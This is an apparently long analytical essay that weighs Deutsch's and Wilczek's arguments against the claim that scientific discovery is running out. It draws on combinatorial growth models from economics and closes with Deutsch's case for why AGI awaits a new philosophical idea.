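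Newton's theory also has what Deutsch calls *reach*. Kepler had found that the planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. Newton explained it, and other people then applied his mechanics to quite different problems. Deutsch's example is the architect Christopher Wren, who used it to work out how far apart the pillars of a building should stand, which earlier builders had judged by eye, from experience. But Deutsch adds that nobody would think of a suspension bridge just from reading Newton, so bridge builders still needed ideas of their own.

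A contributor to *the worldview of david deutsch*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that an explanation is hard to vary when it has no redundant parts, so Deutsch has only renamed Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. But Deutsch rejects simplicity as the basic standard because what counts as simple depends on physics. For example, some calculations that are long on an ordinary computer are short on a quantum one. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* is harsher about the book's philosophy, calling its treatment of twentieth-century philosophers "close to caricature".

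These disputes don't matter much to Deutsch's conclusion. A philosopher who thinks that evidence makes theories more probable, which Deutsch denies, can still agree that people have to invent a theory before they can test it, and the later steps of his argument require little more than that.

### What the laws of nature allow

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can prevent it. He argues by contradiction. If no law forbade some transformation, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Laws of nature explain such regularities, so some law would forbid the transformation after all.

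Deutsch draws from this his principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from the chapter "Optimism", he presents it as a way of explaining failure rather than "prophesying success". According to the principle, when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". The principle therefore still holds if an epidemic destroys a society that would have found the cure a year later.

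The argument for step 3 is valid, but it is close to being true by definition, since any permanent obstacle counts as a consequence of physical law. It leaves open how much the laws of physics rule out, and they might make some things impossible to discover. Deutsch allows for this when he says that nothing can stop the creation of knowledge "other than laws of physics", but the exception could be large. Horgan's particle accelerator for testing string theory, 1,000 light years around, is an obstacle of this kind. Step 3 does not show that a better test exists, though a defender of Deutsch can reply that the size of the machine rules out only one test and that somebody may think of another.

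### Whether people can understand everything

Step 4 begins with the *universal computer*, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer can do whatever any other quantum computer can. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says it follows that no physical object can perform a computation that a universal machine can't. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *David Deutsch* that the human brain is also universal. So a brain can differ from any other thinker's hardware only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with machines. If someone lacked a part of the brain needed for mathematical insight, a device could compute the signals that part would have sent.

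This reasoning assumes that computers can simulate everything in nature, including brains. Most computer scientists would accept that, but Deutsch (2012) notes in *Constructor Theory* that people currently regard the computability of nature as a metaphysical principle. He hopes to restate it as a law of physics.

The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks that some truths may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he agrees with Deutsch that any process is computable in principle but denies that computing something is the same as understanding it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern. A computer can draw it from a few lines of instructions, but nobody could picture it from those instructions alone the way they can picture a square.

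The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar point with Deutsch on Conversations with Tyler in 2021, saying that he would never understand how the prime numbers are distributed. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything, and that he denies only that there is a barrier past which understanding cannot improve. He told Patel that even if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, physicists could write it down and study its properties. Similarly, nobody can picture all of the Mandelbrot set, but mathematicians have proved that it is all in one piece.

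This deals with Rees's example, but being able to run any program doesn't make someone able to write any program, just as owning a typewriter doesn't make someone able to write any novel it could print. Deutsch says that a universal computer starts with almost no knowledge, and that the real problem is to create the knowledge its program needs. Universality suggests that a brain with enough memory could *hold* any explanation. To conclude that people could also *think of* any explanation, Deutsch has to assume that a being able to create some explanations can create them all.

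Deutsch has some evidence for this from animals. Richard Byrne watched wild gorillas use a learned sequence of hand movements to open food that other animals could not. Some had a disabled thumb that made one of the movements useless, but they still made it every time. Deutsch concludes that they had copied the actions without knowing what each was for. If apes explain nothing, humans do not simply have more of an ability that apes have a little of, and Rees's comparison fails. Patel offered a counterexample, a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch thinks an inherited program for jumping on branches could produce the same behaviour. But if animals do have a little creativity, creativity comes in degrees, and human creativity might have a limit too. Deutsch concedes that no one knows whether chimpanzees understand anything.

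Patel also objected that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, so they could hardly create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributes this difficulty to what people have learned and want to learn rather than to their brains, except in cases of brain damage. Whether he is right matters a great deal for education but much less for the growth of knowledge, because only one person needs to make a discovery.

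Horgan takes Rees's side in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He repeats his point that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people do understand a good deal about black holes, so an organ can do more than it evolved to do. Deutsch often points out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, though it only runs the washing machine. Horgan is right that evolution did not guarantee that we could understand everything, but that isn't evidence that our understanding has a limit.

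Deutsch's most sweeping reply is that belief in a barrier to understanding is "logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural", because things beyond the barrier would affect us and we could no more explain them than the whims of Zeus. This goes too far, since an ordinary fact about brains might be enough to limit what they can grasp. He was more careful on Naval's podcast, where he conceded that there could be "a brick wall somewhere". He compared it to a planet from another galaxy that might be about to hit us at half the speed of light, which nobody can rule out but nobody has any reason to expect. That seems right, but it only moves the burden of proof to Rees and doesn't show that there is no wall.

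In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), Rees criticises the idea in his title, but he calls his own view a hunch and accepts that most fields of science have a long way to go before they reach any barrier. He also suggests that a post-human intelligence may grasp what people cannot. If he is right on both counts, knowledge could keep growing long after unaided human brains could no longer follow it.

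### Whether the problems could come to an end

If there were only a limited amount to explain, a mind that could explain everything would eventually have nothing left to explain. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked Deutsch by email whether physics has a final theory. Deutsch replied, "No. I guess that deeper theories will always reveal still deeper problems."

Deutsch takes his examples from the history of gravity. Newton solved the problem of why planets move in the ellipses Kepler had described, but his theory raised new problems. It made gravity act instantly across any distance, and nobody could say what that meant. It also could not explain why the stars had not all fallen together in a universe that had lasted forever, or why the night sky is dark if the universe is endless and full of stars. Deutsch says Einstein's theory solved problems that Newton's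 theory already contained.

Two or three successions of this kind are weak evidence that the same will happen forever. Deutsch can't rely on them in any case, because he rejects *induction*, the practice of inferring a general rule from past cases. His view that people can be wrong about anything doesn't rule out a final theory either. It implies only that physicists could never be certain they had reached one. If some theory of physics were complete and correct, physicists could doubt and test it for a thousand years and find nothing wrong.

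Horgan thinks that there is a contradiction here. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he complains that Deutsch wants science to solve the deepest mysteries and yet to have more mysteries to solve forever. The two wishes are compatible. Someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will reach any number you care to name, but will never have counted them all. In the same way, these two statements are different:

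- For every problem, there is a time by which people have solved it.
- There is a time by which people have solved every problem.

Deutsch accepts that the first could come true and denies the second. When Horgan asked about consciousness, he replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". He expects philosophers, with the help of science, to explain why there is something rather than nothing. He thinks the question will then look misleading, as "who designed the animals" does now.

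Horgan also objects that an endless supply of deep problems would be a radical assumption about the structure of nature. He is right, and Deutsch has given no strong reason to believe it. To refute the claim that discovery is running out, the problems must also be important. Mathematicians could calculate new digits of pi forever without discovering anything that mattered. Discoveries might also get steadily smaller. If each one added half as much to our understanding as the one before, even infinitely many would add only twice as much in total as the first.

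Deutsch also answers Horgan by arguing that it is harmful to believe discovery has an end. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, a reprint of his 2011 review, Horgan (2025) reports that the book associates his thesis with "dogmatism, stagnation and tyranny". Deutsch sees the belief that we have found final answers, or can find them, as the greatest threat to progress, because people who hold it stop looking for mistakes. This is a good reason not to act as though science were over, but a true belief can also have bad effects, so the argument is not evidence about how much remains to be found.

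### Finite matter

People have to store knowledge in something physical, such as brains, books or computers. As Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers* explains, every elementary particle stores some bits of data. Patel suggested to Deutsch that we will only ever be able to reach a finite amount of matter, so the computing we can do with it must be limited.

The objection is serious for anyone who takes "infinity" literally. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. Once a mind with that much memory has been through all of them, it can only repeat itself, even if it erases old ideas to make room for new ones.

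Deutsch replied that the objection depends on a theory of cosmology, and that such theories change about once a decade. Nobody knows how physics works at the very smallest scales either, so nobody knows how tightly information can be packed. He guesses that there is no such limit. But he added that his outlook would hold even if there were one, because people would still choose what to fill the available memory with, and whatever they had learned before the end would have been worthwhile.

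That last point is a large concession. If all the matter within our reach sets a limit, then knowledge is finite, and "no limit" means only that human reason sets none of its own. But that limit is too far away to support the exhaustion claim, or to suggest that people have already found most of the important ideas. A message of just 300 bits, shorter than this sentence would be on a computer, can take more than 10^90 forms, although most of them would be gibberish.

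### Stagnation and the pace of discovery

Patel also asked about the slowdown in economic growth and research productivity over the last fifty years. It looked to him as though people had made the easy discoveries first and would eventually run out of discoveries to make. Deutsch blamed academic life, which he thinks has "stultified the culture" in many fields, though not all. He dates the trouble in theoretical physics to the 1920s. He thinks that without it, physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. He told Cowen that professors had intimidated generations of students out of asking what quantum theory means. He thinks such declines result from specific mistakes that people can undo.

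A bad research culture may have slowed quantum physics, whose history Deutsch knows well, but it is a much less convincing explanation of the figures on research productivity. The chip figures count research by companies, and it is hard to see how the habits of academic physicists could make those companies need 18 times as much research to keep up the same rate of progress. The explanation is also easy to vary, because almost any slowdown in any field could be blamed on a bad research culture. By Deutsch's own standard, that makes it a weak explanation until someone says which habits did the damage and how.

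But he does not need it, because the rest of his argument is compatible with a slowdown. He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee "that we won't start declining tomorrow", and they do not guarantee any particular speed either. Suppose a team of fixed size makes its first discovery in one year and each later discovery takes twice as long as the one before. It will have made six discoveries after a century, nine after a thousand years and nineteen after a million. There is no limit to how many discoveries it will eventually make, but anyone living through the second century would see very little progress. The idea production function gives a milder version of this slowdown when β is positive and the number of researchers stops growing.

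If all five steps are sound and the new problems continue to be important, the exhaustion claim is false, but the rising-effort claim could still be true. Deutsch's principle that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time" doesn't address how much effort it takes to learn more. Horgan objects in his review that physics has stalled for economic reasons, since taxpayers are reluctant to pay for larger accelerators. Deutsch could answer that physicists have not yet learned how to test their theories cheaply. They could both be right, and in either case the next discovery would be expensive.

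### What nobody can predict

Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge. In his dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he imagines asking someone in 1900 what knowledge people would need to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Radioactivity had only just been discovered, and nobody would have suggested studying the uranium atom. The difficulty is partly logical, because to predict exactly what a future theory will say, you would have to state the theory, and then it would no longer be a future theory.

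Forecasters can still predict a great deal. Known laws rule some things out, such as perpetual motion machines. They also allow firm predictions wherever new knowledge will make no difference. Astronomers can give the date of an eclipse centuries ahead, but their prediction of an asteroid's path holds only if nobody learns to deflect it. Forecasters can also make conditional predictions, such as how much power a reactor of a given design would produce if someone built it.

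In Deutsch's view, no one can predict which great discoveries are coming, or that none are. Horgan predicts that none are, which requires some knowledge of what people have not yet discovered. The same objection applies to Deutsch's own expectation that progress will continue, which he keeps separate from his principle of optimism.

It is less clear what Deutsch should say about trends. Nobody in 1971 could have described the inventions that would go into the chips of 2014, yet Moore's law held throughout. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Deutsch would object that a trend is no guide to the future unless someone can explain why it should continue, and trends in technology do sometimes stop without warning. But people can sometimes explain the pace of research. Deutsch agreed with Pinker that knowledge cannot grow faster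 than people can carry out experiments, however fast they or their computers think. If doctors need to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug works, a forecaster can say that the answer will take at least five years, even if nobody has yet thought of the drug.

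## Wilczek's argument that known physics leaves most possibilities unexplored

Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel prize for showing that the force between quarks gets weaker as they get closer together, thinks physicists already know the basic laws that matter for nearly all practical purposes, and that people have only begun to use them. Unlike Deutsch's case against an end to discovery, his doesn't depend on a guess that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems.

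Wilczek put the argument most directly in *Have We Come to the End of Physics?*, a July 2019 Wall Street Journal article that MIT's physics department has republished. He was answering three books with gloomy but contradictory messages. In his summary, Sabine Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* complains that physicists pay too little attention to reality, Richard Dawid's *String Theory and the Scientific Method* holds that they can safely ignore it, and Horgan's *The End of Science* tells them to find something else to do.

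### A high plateau

Wilczek concedes a good deal to Horgan. The Standard Model, which describes the elementary particles and the forces between them, gives complete and well-tested equations for ordinary matter under ordinary conditions, with "ordinary" interpreted very broadly. Physicists had its framework by the 1970s. Wilczek accepts that this success makes further progress harder, and that new fundamental discoveries are unlikely to matter much to engineers, chemists or biologists, whose existing foundations are good enough. According to him, physicists knew all the principles behind 21st-century technology by the 1950s.

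Wilczek gave his reasons to the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview, *Frank Wilczek on the Present and Future of Fundamental Physics*. Experimenters have tested the known laws at very high energies and very low temperatures, and they had a strong incentive to find a failure, since anyone who did could expect a Nobel prize. Living things and machines operate under much milder conditions. Wilczek admits he can't be certain. For example, a force could act only when 27 particles come together, and experiments on two or three particles would miss it. But he would be very surprised if the laws broke down in that way.

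Michelson also thought, in 1894, that the main principles were in place, but physicists then could not explain some of the most familiar facts about the world. Wilczek (2016) recalls in *Physics in 100 years* that even in 1916 they did not know what makes the stars shine or what holds molecules together. Those gaps were a sign that something major was missing from physics. The gaps he lists in today's physics mostly concern the first moments of the universe, the insides of black holes and matter that astronomers detect only by its gravity. A theory that filled them might be as profound as Einstein's but make no difference to the design of engines or drugs.

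### Known laws and unsolved equations

Knowing the laws of physics is very different from knowing what they imply. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Wilczek thinks Dirac's claim is now better supported than ever.

In quantum mechanics, the description of a system grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle has a spin that can point up or down, it takes two numbers to describe the state of one particle, four for two particles, and 2^n for n particles. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and even a speck of dust contains far more particles than that. So the laws of physics determine how every possible material will behave, but we can't easily work out that behavior from them.

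Wilczek's example of progress is the theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Theorists could use it to calculate what happens in violent collisions, but they struggled to apply it to nuclei themselves. By far the most successful approach was to rewrite the equations so that computers could solve them. He expects computers to do the same for chemistry and the study of materials, with calculation first supplementing laboratory experiments and eventually replacing them, as it has in aircraft design. We could then calculate whether any material conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, or is strong enough for a cable reaching from the ground into space. He also predicts that quantum computers will be the main tool of chemistry within 100 years.

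Wilczek compared the situation to geometry when he spoke to Carroll. Some mathematicians try to reduce the number of axioms while others prove new theorems, and in a mature subject the growth comes from the theorems. His favourite physical example is what he calls a *quasiworld*, the inside of a material, where the particles can differ from those in empty space. In a semiconductor, the gap left by a missing electron moves like a positively charged particle, and understanding these "holes" led to the transistor. Wilczek also worked on *anyons*, which belong to neither of the two families that include all particles in empty space. He and others had studied them in theory for almost 40 years before experimenters clearly observed them, inside a material, around 2020.

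A hole in a semiconductor is a detail by Horgan's standard, because it follows from quantum mechanics and exists only in certain materials. Wilczek sees no reason to rank it below a new law. To that extent, they disagree about which discoveries count as great rather than about what scientists will find. Horgan also grants that applied science has much further to go. Wilczek's argument therefore counts heavily against the claim that useful ideas are nearly used up, but does little to challenge Horgan's narrower thesis about fundamental laws.

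### Open questions in fundamental physics

Wilczek thinks fundamental physics also has important questions left. One is what *dark matter*, which makes up most of the mass in the universe, consists of. His candidate is the *axion*, a very light particle that he and Steven Weinberg each proposed. The equations of the strong force contain a number, θ, that physicists might have expected to be close to 1, but experiments show it is smaller than one ten-billionth. A further symmetry in the laws of physics would explain why θ is so small and imply that axions exist. In 2016 Wilczek predicted that experimenters would detect axions within 100 years and possibly much sooner.

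He made a similar prediction about *supersymmetry*, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. He expected physicists to find these partners and see protons decay by 2116. Neither has happened yet. He had hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would produce the partners, but he told Carroll that either the idea is flawed or the particles are a little too heavy for the machine. This experience shows that open questions don't guarantee discoveries, because physicists may know exactly what to look for and be unable to reach it.

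Some of the questions may not have answers of the kind physicists want. Physicists can measure but not explain about two dozen numbers in the Standard Model, such as those that fix the masses of quarks. If the universe has many regions in which these numbers differ, the values we measure may be accidents of where we live. Wilczek takes this possibility seriously, and some of his work on axions implies regions with very different amounts of dark matter. But he thinks physicists who stop looking for explanations now are making "a declaration of victory that excuses surrender".

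Wilczek has since come closer to Horgan on the difficulty of further progress. In *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an interview with Charitos for a newsletter at the physics laboratory CERN, he said that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that the Standard Model "can only be discovered once". Horgan says the same of Darwin's theory. Wilczek therefore accepts that progress in fundamental physics takes increasing effort. He is optimistic because he expects societies to become richer over the next century and more willing to pay for ambitious experiments.

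### Plenty of energy

In his book *Fundamentals* (2021), Wilczek also argues that it will be a long time before physical resources limit people. Resilience's *Can big science be sustained?* (2021), a critical essay by Bart Hawkins Kreps, quotes the main figures. A person who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 3 billion joules a year. In 2020 the world consumed 190 billion times that amount, or about 25 times as much energy per person as the body needs. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 10,000 times more energy than people now use. Wilczek says of technology in general that "there is no end in sight".

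Kreps replies that sunlight is useful only to people who can capture it cheaply, and that Wilczek gives little reason to be confident that they will. He also points out how much energy physics research now uses. The Large Hadron Collider alone draws 200 megawatts when running.

A factor of 10,000 is also less than it seems. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 465 years. That is a long time for an industry but short compared with the unlimited future Deutsch has in mind. Plentiful energy also removes only one obstacle to using ideas. It doesn't show that good ideas are plentiful, which depends on how many arrangements of matter are possible and how many of those are useful.

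### Counting the combinations

Most inventions combine things that already exist, so one way to estimate the supply of possible inventions is to count combinations. Suppose there are n components. Each can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If an invention can use any number of components, each one is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 and so on, or 2^n combinations. (These include the empty one and the n single components.)

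| Components (n) | Pairs, n(n − 1)/2 | Combinations of any size, 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A machine that tested a billion combinations a second would take 13 days to test every combination of 50 components. For 100 components, it would take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economic models of invention, notes that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes.

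This formal version of Wilczek's argument is indisputably right that people have tried only a minute fraction of the combinations the known laws allow. But the count also includes every useless combination, such as the essay's example of chicken ice cream. Two economic models address how much the useful ones are worth and what it costs to find them.

### Weitzman and the cost of testing

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman published a model of *recombinant growth*, in which inventors pair existing ideas, test the pairs, and add those that work to the stock of ideas, where they can be used in further inventions. He had in mind Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Once light bulbs existed, other people could invent headlights and desk lamps.

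*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are viable. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, rounding down, so the stock rises to 149. These form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and they yield another 61 ideas. Because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of ideas, the stock grows by a larger percentage each round from the third on. By the sixth round there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, and by the seventh, 153 million.

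If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. The sixth round would take less than a tenth of that output, but the seventh would cost more than all of it. From then on, growth depends on how many tests people can afford and no longer on the supply of possible ideas, since nobody can test them all.

In a simple version of this later stage, let s be the share of output that a country spends on tests, c the cost of each test, p the chance that it succeeds, and v the amount that a success adds to yearly output. Then

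growth rate of output = p × s × v ÷ c.

If p is 1%, s is 3%, c is $1 million and v is $100 million, output grows by 3% a year. It keeps growing at that rate because a larger economy can afford more tests. Abundant possibilities therefore sustain growth without making it explosive.

Weitzman thought his model fitted the long history of slow growth followed by a sudden take-off. That is some evidence for the model, but many other theories fit the same history. The model fits the record since the 1930s less well. With p, v and c fixed, spending a fixed share of output on research would keep growth steady, but Bloom and colleagues found that American growth slowed while research effort rose 23-fold. In the model, this must mean that tests cost more, fewer succeed, or each success adds proportionately less. Weitzman considered such cases and found that growth can stop if ideas become hard enough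 to combine.

### Jones and the best of many draws

In Weitzman's example, an idea either works or it doesn't. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a model in 2021 in which combinations, or *recipes*, vary in quality. Candles and light bulbs both give light, but people gain from the light bulb because it is better. Once they have the best recipe, they have little use for the second best. Progress therefore depends on the best recipe anyone has found.

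If recipes have random scores that follow a bell curve with an average of zero, half of them beat a score of 0, so an inventor who starts there needs about two tries to find an improvement. The scores are in units of standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. Beating a score of 1 takes about six tries, and beating a score of 5 takes more than three million. Such a distribution is *thin-tailed*, meaning that very high scores are extremely rare.

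The mathematics is simplest for a different thin-tailed distribution, the exponential, in which the share of recipes that score above x is e^(−x). Among 2^n recipes, the expected number that beat x is 2^n × e^(−x). The best recipe should score roughly the value of x at which this number falls to 1, and that is

best score ≈ n × ln 2 ≈ 0.69n.

So the best score is about 7 with 10 components, 35 with 50 and 69 with 100. Going from 50 components to 100 multiplies the number of recipes by a million billion but only doubles the best score. With a bell curve, the best score grows roughly with the square root of n, so the same increase in components raises it only from about 8 to 11.5.

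Jones shows that this can produce steady growth. In the exponential case, a 2% rise in the number of components raises the best score by 2%. But a 2% rise means two new components when there are 100 and four when there are 200, so researchers have to add more each year to keep the percentage constant. If each researcher can add only a limited number a year, the research workforce has to grow. The number of untried recipes therefore explodes even as each percentage gain takes more effort.

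This result assumes that researchers can sort through all the recipes for free and pay only to develop the best ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own thinking similarly, saying that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. Suppose instead that every test costs money and inventors test at random. With 100 components there are about 10^30 recipes. After 10^24 tests, inventors would have tried fewer than one recipe in a million, but their best score would already be about 55, or 80% of the highest available. Raising it by one point would take nearly twice as many additional tests as they had already made.

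Wilczek is right that most possibilities are unexplored, but their number alone doesn't show that most of the value is unexplored too. That depends on how value is distributed among them. If scores have a ceiling, as the efficiency of an engine does, inventors may get close to it early. If the distribution has a fat tail, for example one where the share of recipes scoring above x is 1/x, then the best score roughly doubles with each added component and the richest discoveries are still to come. Nobody knows which distribution describes technology as a whole, and it probably differs from one field to another.

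Some evidence suggests that research does better than random testing from a thin-tailed distribution. In that model, each doubling of the number of tests adds the same 0.69 points, which is a shrinking percentage as the score rises. The American figures imply that each doubling of cumulative research has raised total factor productivity by about 23%. Either good recipes are less rare at the top than the exponential distribution implies, or researchers can tell which recipes are worth testing. They surely can to some extent, since a small change to a good design often gives another good design, and theory rules out many bad ones without a test.

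The advances in computing that Wilczek hopes for could make tests cheaper, because a chemist who can calculate how a material will behave doesn't have to make it. But if the tail is thin, cheaper tests improve the best result only modestly. In the example, if each test cost a thousandth as much, the same budget would raise the best score from 55 to about 62.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl reach a similar conclusion in a 2018 model in which researchers gradually lose the ability to search a growing set of combinations. Progress slows but never stops. They think AI could postpone the slowdown, but that there would eventually be too many combinations for any computer to search. That is true if the search must examine every combination, but less clear if a method can rule out whole classes of them at once, as energy conservation rules out every perpetual motion machine.

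### Deeper theories and new uses

Deutsch and Wilczek both reject the claim that discovery is running out. Deutsch expects ever deeper theories, while Wilczek mainly expects new uses for the ones physicists already have. If physicists found the last fundamental law tomorrow, Deutsch's guess would be wrong, but almost everything Wilczek hopes for in chemistry, computing and materials would still lie ahead.

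Wilczek's argument is better supported than Deutsch's, since the known laws have passed every test and certainly allow an enormous number of things. But it cannot establish Deutsch's claim that discovery has no end, because a fixed set of laws and a limited amount of matter allow only a limited number of arrangements. That difference hardly matters to the question of whether ideas are running out now or will in the next thousand years.

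Deutsch and Wilczek disagree more sharply about what we can predict. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk published in July 2019, Wilczek said that for practical engineering purposes people know the fundamental laws "as well as they're ever going to be known". Deutsch would call that prophecy, and could point again to electricity from uranium, which nobody foresaw in 1900. Wilczek can answer that radioactivity was already an unexplained fact about ordinary matter then, and that he knows of no such fact today. This is a good reason to think he is right, though it can't rule out a surprise.

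Wilczek sometimes sounds like Deutsch, as when he ended his conversation with Carroll by calling physics "a never-ending frontier as far as I can tell". He meant that what counts as "fundamental" changes as physicists advance, so that anyons and time crystals (materials that settle into a repeating motion instead of coming to rest) now raise questions as basic as those about new particles. He was not predicting an endless series of deeper laws.

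### Natural and artificial minds

If discovery is limited by the capacity to search and test, it matters whether machines can do that work. Wilczek has long thought that they can. Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the hypothesis that mind emerges from matter. If so, he reasons, "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and natural and artificial minds differ only in how they are made, though he adds that brains and computers are made very differently. By then he already thought of his laptop as an extension of himself.

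Wilczek developed the argument in "The Unity of Intelligence", his essay in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), which also contains an essay by Deutsch. Wilczek's essay begins with three questions, quoted in bobmorris.biz's *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*, about whether an artificial intelligence can be conscious, creative or evil. He would be very surprised if the answer to any of them were no. His evidence comes partly from the laboratory. He told Carroll that physicists have to shield delicate experiments from vibration and heat, but have never had to shield one from a nearby colleague's thoughts. If the brain obeys the known laws of physics, an engineer could in principle reproduce whatever it does.

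That is a strong argument that machines could have ideas of their own, but it provides no guidance on how to build such a machine. The laws of physics also permitted aeroplanes in Roman times, when nobody knew how to build them.

In *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek compares machines and people more specifically. He says that transistors carry out about 10 billion operations a second, while the brain can distinguish at most about 40 film images a second. (He puts the ratio at a billion or more, though his own figures give 250 million, and they compare one component with a whole visual system.) Computers also make fewer errors, accept new parts and don't die. Brains are more compact, repair themselves and have thousands of connections per cell, compared with about a hundred per unit in a chip. Most important, people learn by acting in the world. He expects engineers to reproduce the brain's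 advantages eventually, so in "The Unity of Intelligence" he calls them transient and those of machines permanent. The essay ends by comparing humans to Archaeopteryx, the early bird, which he calls "a bridge to greater ones".

In 2016 Wilczek predicted that within 100 years computers would become the colleagues and "ultimately the successors" of the physicists who taught them, but in 2019 he thought AI would take decades, if not centuries, to overtake human intelligence. AI's progress in theoretical physics has been much faster than that suggests. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from unpublished results, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the problems, but physicists had chosen them and already knew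 that they had answers. The New York Times' *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* adds that neither people nor machines can settle what the universe is like by thought alone, because several theories may fit the existing data, so someone still has to build telescopes or accelerators to test them.

Wilczek now works with ChatGPT every day. He told Charitos that it has made writing less lonely and lets him move between subjects much more easily. He also thought it lacked curiosity, failed to notice its own mistakes and never surprised him with a question. He is waiting for an AI that invents a game like chess instead of playing one. He doesn't think these limits are inherent. In 2019 he said that steady improvement in computer chips had done at least as much for AI as clever algorithms.

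## Whether AI is waiting for an idea nobody has had

Deutsch thinks faster chips matter much less, at least for AGI. He uses the term to mean a program that creates new explanations, and he thinks nobody has yet had the idea needed to write one. He expects someone to find that idea, which fits his view that ideas are not exhausted, though he thinks most AI researchers are looking in the wrong place.

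Deutsch made the case in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shorter version. He judged that the field had by then made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in sixty years.

### The argument of "Creative Blocks"

The essay starts from Deutsch's point that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, brains included, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out a quicker way to the same conclusion: if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. But Deutsch's longer argument also implies that, if all general-purpose computers can run the same programs, we already have the right kind of machine and lack only the right program.

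Deutsch thinks more computing power won't help, because a faster computer only runs the same program faster. *Aeon Magazine* (2014), a blog post with extracts from the full essay, includes his comparison to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough. The comparison works for a program that somebody has written out in full, but less well for machine learning, where engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. A bigger computer lets the procedure search further, so it can produce a different program as well as a faster one. The universality of computation doesn't settle whether one of those programs could create explanations.

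Deutsch has another argument that does apply to training. Programmers usually begin with a specification, such as a table that gives the Fahrenheit figure for each Celsius one. The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes his argument that this wouldn't work for a program meant to explain dark matter, because nobody could list the acceptable explanations without having already thought of them, and then they wouldn't be new.

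One contributor objects that no list is necessary, because the program could make up hypotheses at random and check each one against the astronomical data. People can recognise answers they could not have produced, as when someone checks a proof. But random guessing is hopeless in practice. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down is one of about 10^301 strings of that length, so a useful program has to start from guesses far better than random. Another contributor wrote that calling creativity "just search" is like calling dark matter "just physics". He took Deutsch's real point to be that nobody knows how to make a machine find reasonable hypotheses quickly.

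Deutsch calls the problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, but his account is not detailed enough to turn into a program. Deutsch wants a theory of how minds come up with conjectures, and he thinks researchers need it before they can build anything.

He also denies that better prediction would be enough. He had seen calendars with years beginning with "19" on thousands of days, yet he was not surprised when the year began with "20". A machine that only extended the pattern would have predicted "19" again. One critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that this is true only of a machine that has seen nothing but a short list of years. With more experience, it would have learned how counting works and would predict that 2000 follows 1999.

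Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that prediction can require understanding. To predict the name the detective announces at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out who did it. So a perfect predictor of text would have to explain some things, but training may never produce one. Deutsch could reply that the novelist had already thought of the solution, whereas a scientist has to find one that nobody has thought of.

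"Creative Blocks" ends more hopefully. Deutsch reasons that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the instructions for doing so must lie in the small part of our DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the answer "cannot be all that difficult", and that a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be one of the best ever.

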